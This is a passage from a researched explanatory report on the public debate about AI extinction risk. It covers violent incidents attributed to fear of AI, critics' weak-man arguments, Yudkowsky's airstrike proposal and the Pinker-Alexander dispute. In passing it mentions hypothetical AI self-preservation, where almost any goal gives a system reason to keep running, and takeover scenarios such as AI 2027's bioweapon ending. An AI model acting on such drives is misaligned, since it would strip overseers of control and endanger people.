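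None of this answers Serazio, because he makes no claim about intentions. But his argument depends on fear making customers or investors keener, and his own research gives some reason to doubt that it does. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. The companies evidently don't expect fear to win over ordinary customers, though investors may be different.

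Another version of the suspicion is that the leading companies exaggerate the danger to attract regulation that would keep out smaller rivals. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits (Axios quotes him). The lobbying he describes is a good reason to distrust the companies' calls for restraint, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that they are raising the alarm in order to be regulated, unless they want only rules they have written themselves.

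Whatever the companies' motives, people with no AI shares to sell had given the same warning long before. Listeners have reason to check a self-interested speaker's claim against more independent sources, such as Bengio and many academic researchers, who are also worried.

### Who counts as an expert?

Prospect raised an objection that applies even if everyone involved was sincere. It found "dismayingly" little scrutiny of where the claims came from, because journalists assumed that the people who make AI must know best. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, complains about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In her view the media believe industry insiders too readily, whether they are enthusiastic or terrified, and ignore critics or confine them to a "sceptics box". Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, fears that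 rules built around "a future fantasy" would distract governments from the power that technology companies already have.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, was blunter, saying that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking your air-conditioning technician about climate change (Kleine Zeitung quotes him in German). The comparison is unfair to Coxon's most quoted claim, which was about what his colleagues believe. He worked with them for three years, so he is very well qualified to report that, though less qualified to predict that AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything". The comparison also doesn't fit Hubinger, whose job is to study how to keep AI under control.

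VandeHei and Allen give the usual defence of listening to insiders, which is that insiders see models the public hasn't seen. The two had talked to dozens of people in these companies over several months and found them increasingly frightened. VandeHei and Allen also concede that such vague warnings are impossible to validate.

Seeing unreleased models should help someone judge how capable the next ones will be. It helps much less in judging whether governments would react in time or whether a takeover would kill everyone, and estimates of extinction depend heavily on both. Hinton himself told CNN in August that anyone who gives such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", according to Scribner. Bender is right that a figure of 10 per cent is not a measurement, even if it comes from someone with a laboratory job or a Nobel prize.

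But this doesn't show that the figure is too high. Prospect argues that the real answer to the insiders is about "the framing" rather than the probabilities, so it leaves open how large the risk is. A wider range of experts might give a lower or higher estimate.

Two of the week's explanatory articles partly support Bender's complaint about sceptics. The Los Angeles Times quoted David Krueger, who wants to "stop AI now", but attributed the case for optimism to unnamed "optimists". Scribner did quote a named sceptic, LeCun, who runs an AI company and thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

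## Which violent acts have been linked to fear of AI?

People who think fear of AI leads to violence mostly cite three cases. The best documented by far is from April 2026, when someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The man accused of it has pleaded not guilty. The other two cases are earlier. Six deaths are connected with a cult-like group known as the Zizians, and in November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after callers told police that a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI was threatening to murder people there.

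A suspect can be connected to people who worry about AI takeover in four ways: sharing their belief that AI threatens humanity, having contact with them (for instance on a public forum), belonging to one of their organisations, or being encouraged by them to be violent. Encouragement would make someone else partly responsible, but a shared belief implicates nobody else, since hundreds of published AI researchers also see a serious risk of extinction.

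| Case | Shared belief | Contact | Membership | Encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Altman's home | Yes | Public forums of PauseAI and Stop AI | None known | None known |
| Deaths connected with the Zizians | Reported for the leader, but no known role in the deaths | The leader came from the rationalist community | That community is informal | None reported from outside the group |
| Lockdown of OpenAI's offices | Yes | Yes | Co-founder of Stop AI, which later removed him | None reported |

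### The attack on Altman's home

*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement, alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit incendiary device at Altman's property at about 3.37 a.m. on 10 April. The device set fire to the top of a driveway gate, and nobody was hurt. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there.

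According to Villalobos, officers found a three-part document that he had apparently written. In the first part, "Your Last Warning", he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, called on others to kill and commit crimes, and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. The second part was about "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived.

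Before the attack, he told reporters for the podcast *The Last Invention* that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". He had also written online of "a race to the grave", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’*. His lawyer, the public defender Diamond Ward, doesn't dispute that he feared AI. She told reporters that he had publicly advocated "peaceful measures" against the danger (Newsday, 2026).

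Ward blames the suspect's actions on a mental health crisis and says he had no desire to harm anyone. She told a bail hearing in May that he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. The prosecutor replied that he had planned for weeks. The judge accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill but kept him in custody, saying "I have to protect the public", according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*.

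Both explanations could be partly right. Someone in a psychotic episode may act on a fear that many people share who would never be violent. But if Ward is right about the illness, the case is weaker evidence that the fear alone leads people to violence.

The state charges, which include two counts of attempted murder, are the more serious. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged with Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) alleges that he meant to kill a man who lived at the house and anyone else inside. Newsday reports possible sentences of 19 years to life. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. The legal definition of "firearm" in this charge includes incendiary devices.

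Federal prosecutors have not charged him with terrorism. They said they would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he wanted to change public policy or coerce officials (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026).

In July Ward said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which generally means treatment instead of an ordinary prosecution, but the defence was not seeking it at that point. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). In late October Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) reported that he had pleaded not guilty to the state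 and federal charges, and did not mention a verdict.

### Thirty-four messages

Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that none contained an explicit call to violence, but that moderators flagged one as ambiguous and warned him. It adds that he had no role in the group, joined no campaigns, attended no events and received no support.

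This account comes from the group itself, which has an obvious interest in keeping its distance from him. PauseAI also admits that a moderator began deleting his messages after the attack, as part of the usual process for banning a user, and stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them. But some of the messages are public, and *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes one he wrote in December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act". A campaigner could have written the same words about a petition, although they sound sinister after a firebombing.

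He also joined Stop AI's public forum, where he introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Stop AI says it answered with a firm yes and that he then stopped posting, several months before the attack. If these accounts are accurate, both groups discouraged him when he approached the subject of violence. The accounts don't reveal how everything else he read there affected him. Some critics blame the groups' warnings of extinction, even though the groups never called for violence.

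PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Stop AI said he had never been a member and that its leaders were "deeply committed to nonviolence in both actions and statements". On the day of the attack, the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest single funder, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz called violence immoral and ineffective.

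Some people online approved of the violence, but Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* found that they were mainly outside the AI world. One Instagram user asked where to contribute to a bail fund. Transformer quotes only a few such comments, so it is unclear how many people approved.

It is less certain that he acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout two days before the attack, and that they suspected she might be a co-conspirator. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and the report does not connect her with a campaign group.

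### The shot two days later

Early on Sunday 12 April, someone fired a shot from a moving vehicle outside Altman's home. Police arrested two people on suspicion of *negligent* discharge of a firearm, according to The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing*, though some accounts treat the shooting as a second attack on Altman. Transformer reports that police released the two pending investigation and that they reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama. No reported evidence links them to fear of AI, so the shooting shouldn't be counted as violence by people worried about AI.

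### The Zizians

The deaths connected with the Zizians are the most serious events that critics cite, but their connection to AI is harder to establish. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, says that the group "was linked to six deaths". This does not necessarily mean that its members killed six people, since the six could include members as well as victims.

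The group's leader, Ziz LaSota, came from the rationalist community, an online community interested in technology and philosophy, where worry about AI is common. Abrams writes that LaSota gradually came to believe that AI would become a threat to humanity and to embrace violence to stop it. Many other rationalists shared this belief about AI but were peaceful.

Abrams calls LaSota an "ultraradical" within the community and says that LaSota does not represent it as a whole. These remarks describe a break in outlook, but not when LaSota and other rationalists parted ways or who cut off whom. The community also has no membership list, so it is hard to say when someone has left.

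Even if LaSota did want to use violence against AI, that wouldn't mean any of the six people died for that reason. Abrams gives no motive for any of the deaths and doesn't mention a victim who worked on AI. The essay is a short opinion piece that treats the allegations against Moreno-Gama as fact, so it is a weak source for what the Zizians did and why. This evidence connects the six deaths to a group whose leader came from a community worried about AI, but it doesn't show that fear of AI caused the violence.

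### The lockdown of OpenAI's offices

In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. According to Goldman, callers had told police that Sam Kirchner, a 27-year-old co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to go to several of the company's offices in the city and "murder people". Her article describes no attack on the offices. It is not established whether Kirchner said what the callers reported, or whether he meant it.

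Goldman reports that Kirchner disappeared after allegedly assaulting another Stop AI leader during an internal dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He was still missing in April 2026. The alleged assault is the only physical violence in this case.

Kirchner had a much closer link to an organisation than Moreno-Gama did, because he co-founded Stop AI. He and his co-founder, Guido Reichstadter, had earlier belonged to PauseAI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, says she expelled them because they favoured illegal civil disobedience. Stop AI says it removed both men in 2025, but that date isn't precise enough to show whether Kirchner was still a member when the callers contacted police.

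Reichstadter was jailed in December 2025 for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises, and he had staged a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, but neither counts as violence. If Goldman's account of the dispute is right, Kirchner clashed with his own group over whether to remain nonviolent, which suggests that its other leaders were not encouraging him to become violent.

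### What a handful of cases says about rates

A wider search also finds few attacks, and not all of them concern takeover. Exame reports on a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which examined two attacks in April 2026 on people connected with AI or data centres, neither of them fatal. One was the attack on Altman's home. In the other, an unidentified person fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a local data centre, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Residents had objected to the project's water and electricity use and to pollution, so the shooter may never have thought about AI takeover. The researchers found no coordinated campaign, though they think opposition to AI could become a new motive for terrorism.

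Threats are more common than attacks, and their motives also vary. San Francisco police have responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026). One man who allegedly threatened the children of Anthropic employees was angry about a supposed theft.

Calculating a rate from such cases would require knowing how many people they came from, and there seems to be no public membership total for either PauseAI or Stop AI. Other figures give only a rough sense of scale. PauseAI has groups in 17 countries, and 681 people signed up as volunteers in the week of Jacob Coxon's warning in September, compared with about 100 per week earlier in the summer. Pull the Plug, a newer group that disrupts industry events, has about 300 members. These numbers come from *Pull the plug*, a news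 report on the Argentine sports site Formosa Deportiva.

If 10,000 people are active in groups like these and one carries out a violent attack in a given year, the observed rate is 1 in 10,000, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800 (a 95 per cent confidence interval). With three attacks, the range would still run from about 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 1,100. A clean record in a small group is no more informative, because even if none of 300 members did anything violent in a year, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100.

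The number of cases also depends on which group someone looks at. If Moreno-Gama is guilty, he counts as a case among people who fear extinction and among users of PauseAI's Discord, but not among PauseAI's members. Anyone who picks the group after learning about the attack can make the rate of violence look alarming or negligible.

Even an accurate rate wouldn't show that fear of AI makes people violent. Researchers would have to compare people who fear AI with people of similar age and mental health who don't, and three very different cases are far too few for that.

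## How do critics judge the whole field by its fringe, and are they right to?

Critics of the AI safety community often quote its most extreme members and then dismiss everyone who worries about AI takeover. This is usually unfair, but not always. Yudkowsky's remarks about airstrikes raise a real question for anyone who wants a binding ban on superintelligence. But we can learn very little from the firebombing at Sam Altman's home in April 2026 about the hundreds of published researchers who also see a serious risk of catastrophe.

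### Weak men, straw men and bad company

The philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin described the problem in *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006). In the familiar form, a critic distorts an opponent's view and refutes the distortion. In the other, the critic accurately reports the view of one of a group's weakest and least representative members, then treats refuting that person as refuting the whole group. Talisse and Aikin call this opponent a weak man.

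Scott Alexander popularised the idea of the weak man in a 2014 essay, *Weak Men Are Superweapons*. A group can answer a straw man by pointing out that nobody believes it, but a weak man is a bad argument that somebody does believe. Alexander also argued that attacking a weak man harms the whole group, even if the critic never mentions the other members, because listeners come to think less of everyone in the same category.

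RealClearBooks' *Against Safetyism* (2023) is a nearly pure example of judging the field by its fringe. Its examples of the "most extreme sci-fi speculations" about AI include Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help create it. Few AI safety researchers take the basilisk seriously, and none of the main policy proposals depends on it. The article's other example, the paperclip maximizer, is a fairer target because people worried about AI takeover often mention it, though they mean it as an illustration rather than a forecast.

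Guilt by association lets a critic connect an opponent with somebody disreputable instead of refuting them. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) quotes Donald Trump's claim that the people warning about AI "are the same people" who said climate change would end the world. In *Existential Risks in an Age of Science* (2026), the philosopher Schliesser describes the two groups as "almost completely distinct", though he gives no figures. Mother Jones also describes a *New York Post* story that linked supporters of a slowdown, including Amodei, to effective altruism. That movement's best-known backers include the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, whose crimes have no bearing on whether anyone can control a superintelligence.

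If many of the people who warn about AI learned the arguments in the same community, that shared background does make their agreement weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers. The computer scientist Cal Newport made roughly this point in the *New York Times*, writing that apocalyptic talk from AI leaders is "representative of how Rationalists always think about A.I."

The journalist Singal, in *Will AI Kill You?*, calls Newport's column an example of the "weirdo argument", which dismisses AI risk because many of the people who believe in it are odd. Singal, who donates to effective altruist causes and admits he may be biased, agrees that they often are. But he objects that Newport presented the Chinese government and Nvidia's Jensen Huang as the calmer alternative, when Huang has more reason than anyone to oppose a panic. Newport's point about shared assumptions is a good reason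 to discount agreement among Berkeley rationalists, but less reason to discount the 51 per cent of researchers in AI Impacts' survey who put the risk at 10 per cent or more, since most of them have probably never attended a rationalist meeting.

### From a quotation to a movement

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared people who worry about AI risk to a cult and called some of them "extremely extreme". His evidence included proposals for airstrikes on data centres and for risking nuclear war, both from a single article by Yudkowsky. He also raised two serious objections. The first is that AI has no evolved drive to survive. People who worry about AI risk reply that almost any goal gives a system reason to keep itself running. The second is that nobody can say what observation would show that the danger isn't real. The Forecasting Research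 Institute's study gives this objection some support, since one of the best tests its participants could find would have narrowed their disagreement by only about a percentage point.

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X in August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He was describing one scenario, in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and quickly becomes godlike. He quoted nobody, and by saying "Doomer" he extended his criticism to worried people in general. Many of them don't rely on that scenario, and the gradual handover of control that Growiec and Prettner describe requires several competing firms rather than a single winner. But Sacks had a point about the scenario itself. The leading companies' models were close in ability at the time, which was evidence against a sudden runaway lead. METR's finding in November 2026 that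 AI was speeding up Anthropic's research makes that evidence less reassuring.

The label also makes it easy to move from criticizing one person to criticizing a group. According to Texas Public Radio, rival factions often use "AI Doomers" as a derisive name for effective altruists, many of whom give modest estimates of the risk or work on something else.

The online publication *Dossier* went further in April 2026, within days of the firebombing of Altman's home. *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* quotes Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark and the 2023 statement on extinction risk, then extends its criticism to effective altruists and "AI 'safety' advocates" in general, and treats the suspect as one of their followers. But Altman also signed the 2023 statement, so if signing it makes someone part of the radical movement, he is part of it too. The article also counts the gunfire near his home two days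 later as part of the same wave, though no reported evidence connects it to fear of AI. Its remaining argument is a philosophical challenge about what the belief in extinction would justify, which deserves a proper answer.

The 2025 essay in the magazine *Palladium* is better criticism. It discusses Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom by name and lists organisations from the Center for AI Safety to PauseAI. It says "AI Doomers" as a group believe that superintelligence will arrive very soon, generally within five or ten years. A few paragraphs later it concedes that the "sharpest" of them are not strongly committed to short timelines. This is close to a textbook weak man, because the essay's description of the group leaves out the people it considers the group's best thinkers.

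*Palladium*'s main objection still holds, because it is about strategy and applies whatever date people have in mind. Warnings that superintelligence was possible and would be immensely powerful helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. The essay predicts that governments will react the same way, and that those convinced of AI's importance will develop it for military use instead of stopping it. The US Defense Department responded to Jacob Coxon's warning by saying that the country "will continue to be AI DOMINANT!", according to Texas Public Radio. This doesn't prove the prediction, but campaigners who want Washington to take superintelligence seriously need a reason to expect a different reaction.

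*Palladium* is less convincing when it claims that supporters of a slowdown, apart from Yudkowsky, cannot explain what they would do with the extra time. That may have been true in 2025, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since published a plan for using the years to 2040.

Critics on the left make a different argument. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, group together seven ideologies whose initials form the acronym, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics and quote Bostrom, among others. They criticize both people who want to build superintelligence and people who fear it. Prospect similarly calls the distinction between "boosters"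 and "doomers" less clear than it seems, since both insist on the technology's awesome power.

Most of this is guilt by association rather than a weak-man argument, because it concerns where the ideas came from. An idea can be true even if its origins are ugly, and Hinton and Bengio reached their concern through machine learning. But Gebru and Torres also argue that engineers can't properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, and should build systems with a defined purpose instead. That argument doesn't depend on any link to eugenics. Someone who fears AI takeover could accept it completely, and it would be a good argument for banning superintelligence.

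Gebru and Torres's critique is part of a longer dispute. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months, and it gathered more than 30,000 signatures. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the reaction as the start of an "identity-based conflict" between people concerned about AI's existing harms and people concerned about future ones. When a dispute is about identity, people feel they are winning if they can show that the other side includes someone foolish or sinister.

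### What Yudkowsky wrote about airstrikes

Andreessen and many later critics rely on Yudkowsky's *Time* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* (2023), published a week after that letter. He thought a six-month pause was far too little and wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He also wanted states to track sales of advanced chips and limit how much computing power anyone could use.

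He then considered a country outside the agreement that started building a large computing cluster. He wrote that governments should fear a broken moratorium more than a war between nations, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of nuclear war if that was necessary to prevent large training runs.

Liron Shapira, a PauseAI member who hosts debates about AI risk, recalls that Andreessen treated the word "airstrikes" as proof that the movement was violent. Shapira thinks Andreessen plainly misread it, because Yudkowsky was talking about enforcing a treaty, and any serious treaty needs a penalty for breaking it. After the April attack, Shapira invited Steven Balik, an activist short seller, to argue the other side. Balik said Yudkowsky was "calling for bombing stuff" and called him an "esoterrorist", but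 also thought he was "full of hot air more than anything".

Neither description is quite right. The article doesn't invite private citizens to attack anyone, so it gives no support to the man accused of firebombing Altman's home. But Shapira's version is gentler than the original. Yudkowsky wanted to bomb data centres even in countries that had never joined the agreement and so had broken no promise. International law generally allows force only in self-defence or with the UN Security Council's approval. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop a weapons programme, the Security Council condemned it. Yudkowsky did call for violence, in the same sense as anyone who supports a preventive military strike. People can reasonably find that reckless without confusing it with terrorism.

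### Does believing in extinction justify violence?

*Dossier* presents the most serious version of the charge against the whole field. Suppose AI has a real chance of killing everyone, and the right act is always the one with the best expected results. If petitions and laws are failing, violence that made extinction even slightly less likely would seem justified. The people who spread the belief that AI could kill everyone would then have built, in *Dossier*'s words, "an ideology with no logical ceiling on justified action", even if they condemned each attack afterwards.

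A common reply is that violence would not work. But with about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion cut in the risk of extinction would save eight lives in expectation. To reject violence, someone who reasons purely by expected lives saved therefore has to show that it would make things worse overall, not just that it is unlikely to help.

There are good reasons to think violence would not work. Several companies in several countries are building advanced AI, and any of them can replace a chief executive or a building. An attack frightens the public away from the cause and gives governments a reason to treat its peaceful supporters as suspects. It also makes it much harder to get the cooperation between laboratories and governments that any slowdown requires. The critic can still answer that this is only a forecast. It leaves open that violence would be right if it worked, and an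 isolated or disturbed person may well expect it to work.

A stronger reply is that some acts are wrong whatever the stakes. *Dossier* asserts that none of the prominent figures has said what should happen if peaceful means fail. Yudkowsky had addressed the underlying reasoning in his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He argued that humans are prone to find convincing reasons for grabbing power or harming others, so they should keep to ethical prohibitions even when breaking one seems to be for the greater good. On this view, someone who concludes they ought to kill for humanity has mainly learned that their reasoning has gone wrong, and the prohibition still applies if peaceful means fail.

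One reply is that many philosophers who accept such limits allow exceptions when enough lives are at stake, as they would be with extinction. But those exceptions normally apply only when the disaster is close to certain, the harmful act would prevent it, and nothing else would. Someone worried about AI takeover is guessing at its probability and can't know that an attack would reduce it. There may also be other ways to prevent it, since in 2026 senators and heads of laboratories are openly discussing a slowdown.

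The last reply separates private attacks from lawful enforcement by states. Governments can give warnings, inspect facilities and answer to voters and courts, while a lone attacker decides in secret who deserves to die. Most people accept this distinction in other areas, since someone can want laws against burglary without wanting to shoot burglars. The distinction fully defends supporters of regulation, but it is a weaker defense of Yudkowsky's article, because a strike on a country that never joined the agreement might not be lawful and would still kill the people inside the building.

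*Dossier*'s argument would also condemn many beliefs unrelated to doom. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen wrote that it is "a form of murder" when people die because others stopped the AI that could have saved them from existing. By *Dossier*'s reasoning, anyone who believed him would have grounds to attack the people slowing AI down. Almost nobody draws this conclusion, because almost nobody thinks the size of a harm is enough to justify violence.

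A high estimate of the risk also doesn't determine what someone wants done about it. Michael Vassar, a former president of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the chance of doom by 2050 in the tens of per cent. Yet he calls the people campaigning for a pause "bad people", according to Shapira in *Michael Vassar Says Rationalists Are DOOMING the World*.

The part of the charge that remains is a claim about psychology. If millions of people hear that a few companies may kill everyone they love, one of them may become violent, regardless of what the argument implies. There are too few known cases to show how large this effect is. It would give people who issue such warnings a good reason to say clearly and often that violence is wrong, as the leading groups do, but it wouldn't be evidence that the warnings are false.

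### When the fringe does count against the field

Critics can reasonably judge a whole group by an extreme member if that member is in fact typical, if the group's leaders endorse the member's view, or if beliefs the whole group shares lead to that view. The table applies these tests to the views and acts that critics mention most.

| View or act | Typical? | Do leaders endorse it? | Do shared beliefs lead to it? |
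|---|---|---|---|
| Near certainty of disaster | No. Nine of 59 people at the February 2026 summit gave 70% or more | Some do, including Yudkowsky and Soares | Only with further beliefs about how hard alignment is |
| A ban that governments enforce by military force | Unknown | Yudkowsky and Soares do | Partly, for people who want a binding worldwide ban |
| Private violence | No | No. The leading groups condemn it | No |

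Yudkowsky's views are extreme, but he is influential. He founded the forum where many specialists discuss AI, and politicians read his book. Refuting him is therefore worthwhile, and a critic who does so commits the weak-man fallacy only if they claim to have refuted Christiano or Hinton as well.

Critics also have a practical excuse. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, three founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that "there is no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unites the AI safety community. They chose to answer Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which was sensible because it is the best-known statement of the case and its authors stand by every word. But the lack of a single text is also a sign that the community holds many different views. Schliesser found "much heterogeneity" when he looked closely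 at the people he calls doomerist, and answering several texts would have covered more of that range.

The dispute over a worldwide ban is the most awkward for moderates. If a ban bound only the countries that agreed to it, the most reckless country could still build superintelligence alone. Supporters of a ban therefore need some answer to the problem Yudkowsky raised, even if it is sanctions or control of the chip supply rather than bombs. Few of the effective altruists in the informal poll on pausing AI wanted human-level AI never to be built, so the question is awkward for only a minority of them and hardly affects the larger number who want safety standards, more research, or the ability to slow down later.

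### The same habit in reverse

Worried people also choose easy opponents. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander answers unnamed "cynical commentators" who think the AI companies' warnings are a ploy. He calls all their stories "clearly false", partly because the heads of the companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. This is persuasive against a plot, but it doesn't apply to Michael Serazio's more careful version of the criticism, which makes no claim about anyone's intentions.

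In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi) writes, "The usual suspects are fighting back using the usual tactics." Like "doomer", the phrase invites readers to recognise a type and skip the argument. But he also makes a real point against the marketing theory: companies keen to spread fear would not discourage their own staff from talking about it.

Many sceptics of AI takeover make arguments that are easy to rebut. The AI specialist Jerry Kaplan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that extinction by AI is "a made-up risk" that people believe in mainly because of films and science fiction (Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*). Kaplan can't rule it out, but compares it to the possibility of aliens landing tomorrow. An advocate could correctly reply that the source of a fear doesn't show whether it is justified. But that reply wouldn't address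 the well-informed sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, who are much harder to answer and far less famous.

### Pinker and Alexander

The longest public quarrel of autumn 2026 was between Alexander and Steven Pinker, who both value fair argument and accused each other of arguing unfairly. On 20 September Alexander told Pinker on X that he had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate. He accused Pinker of saying, or boosting others who said, that only men fear AI, that people with "unconventional lifestyles" can't be trusted, and that everyone should laugh worried people out of the room.

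Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined the debate, calling it "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He wrote that he had never called Alexander names, and that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. He stood by his view that most "doomer scenarios" are preposterous, starting with the paperclip maximizer.

Pinker's denial doesn't fully answer Alexander's complaint, which was that he boosted other people's insults as well as making his own. Someone can boost insults without ever calling anyone a name. Pinker had also made a remark of this kind himself. *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as saying that the people worried about AI share a "bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. He added that these communities had gone from preventing malaria to "seeding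 the galaxy with supercomputers". The remark about membership is guilt by association, and the one about supercomputers is a weak man. But the charge of a bad epistemic habit is substantive. Pinker meant stacking one doubtful assumption on another, and Carlsmith's six steps show how much such an argument depends on each assumption.

Pinker's letter also admits that he underestimated language models and did not expect AI companies to release products so recklessly, according to IT之家's Chinese summary, *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight.

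Alexander replied with an open letter of his own. He agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth and said he hadn't proposed one for that purpose. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been "dishonorable" and wanted to read Pinker's words back to him on stage, asking "Really? Really?" after each sentence.

Alexander has a fair complaint. Pinker had described the worried view as treating superintelligence as "perfect omniscience", but Alexander says his argument requires only that AI will at some point exceed human intelligence, which is a much weaker claim. Alexander stretches Pinker's words too, though. He writes that at each new generation of models Pinker seemed to think further improvement implausible, and part of his evidence is a line from 2023, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Someone who doubts that AI will improve exponentially can still expect it to improve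 substantially.

Pinker's second reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), came out on 23 November. It opens with the ending of *AI 2027* in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Quoting the scenario against Alexander is fair, since he co-wrote it. Pinker then remarks that 2027, which the scenario's authors had called the most likely year, is "about six weeks from now". A hurried reader would conclude that Alexander expected everyone to die within months, but the killing happens in mid-2030 in the passage Pinker quotes. Pinker mentions that the authors' median dates were later than 2027, but not that the year refers to a different event.

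A similar shift of dates happened in climate politics. The Hinternet's *On Doomerism* recalls that critics took a 2018 retweet by Greta Thunberg as a prediction that humanity had only until 2023 to solve the problem. When 2023 came, they pointed out that everyone was still here. *AI 2027* invites the same treatment because it has a year in its title. Many people will presumably declare it refuted on 1 January 2028, whatever its authors said about their uncertainty.

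Pinker had earlier been the target of such criticism himself. *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019) reports that in January 2019 Torres, who later co-wrote the TESCREAL critique, attacked Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now* in *Salon* and urged readers to search it for hidden errors. That October, *Salon*'s *Steven Pinker, Sam Harris and the epidemic of annoying white male intellectuals* (2019) accused the book's chapter on existential threats of out-of-context quotations and "condescending straw-man attacks".

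Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, noticed that Alexander and Pinker disagree little about what to do. Both think AI is dangerous and needs regulation, and neither wants to ban it. But Alexander wants an international agreement to slow development, which goes well beyond the safety engineering Pinker recommends. They also differ enormously on the probability of extinction, which Alexander has put at between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points". Narayanan and Kapoor make the same objection at greater length, without criticizing anyone for the group they belong to.

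## What does the attention to extreme views do to public opinion?

Hearing the case for AI catastrophe makes some people more worried, at least for a few hours. But Americans were already uneasy about AI before the alarm of September 2026. Most want it slowed rather than stopped, and few had made it a political priority. Nobody seems to have tested whether the most extreme voices on AI help or hurt the moderates, so that is still largely a matter of opinion.

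### How many people expect AI to destroy humanity?

In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely each of five predictions about AI was to come true "at some point in the future". Twenty per cent said it was very likely that "AI will destroy humanity" and 34 per cent said it was somewhat likely. Together they made up 53 per cent, rather than 54, because of rounding.

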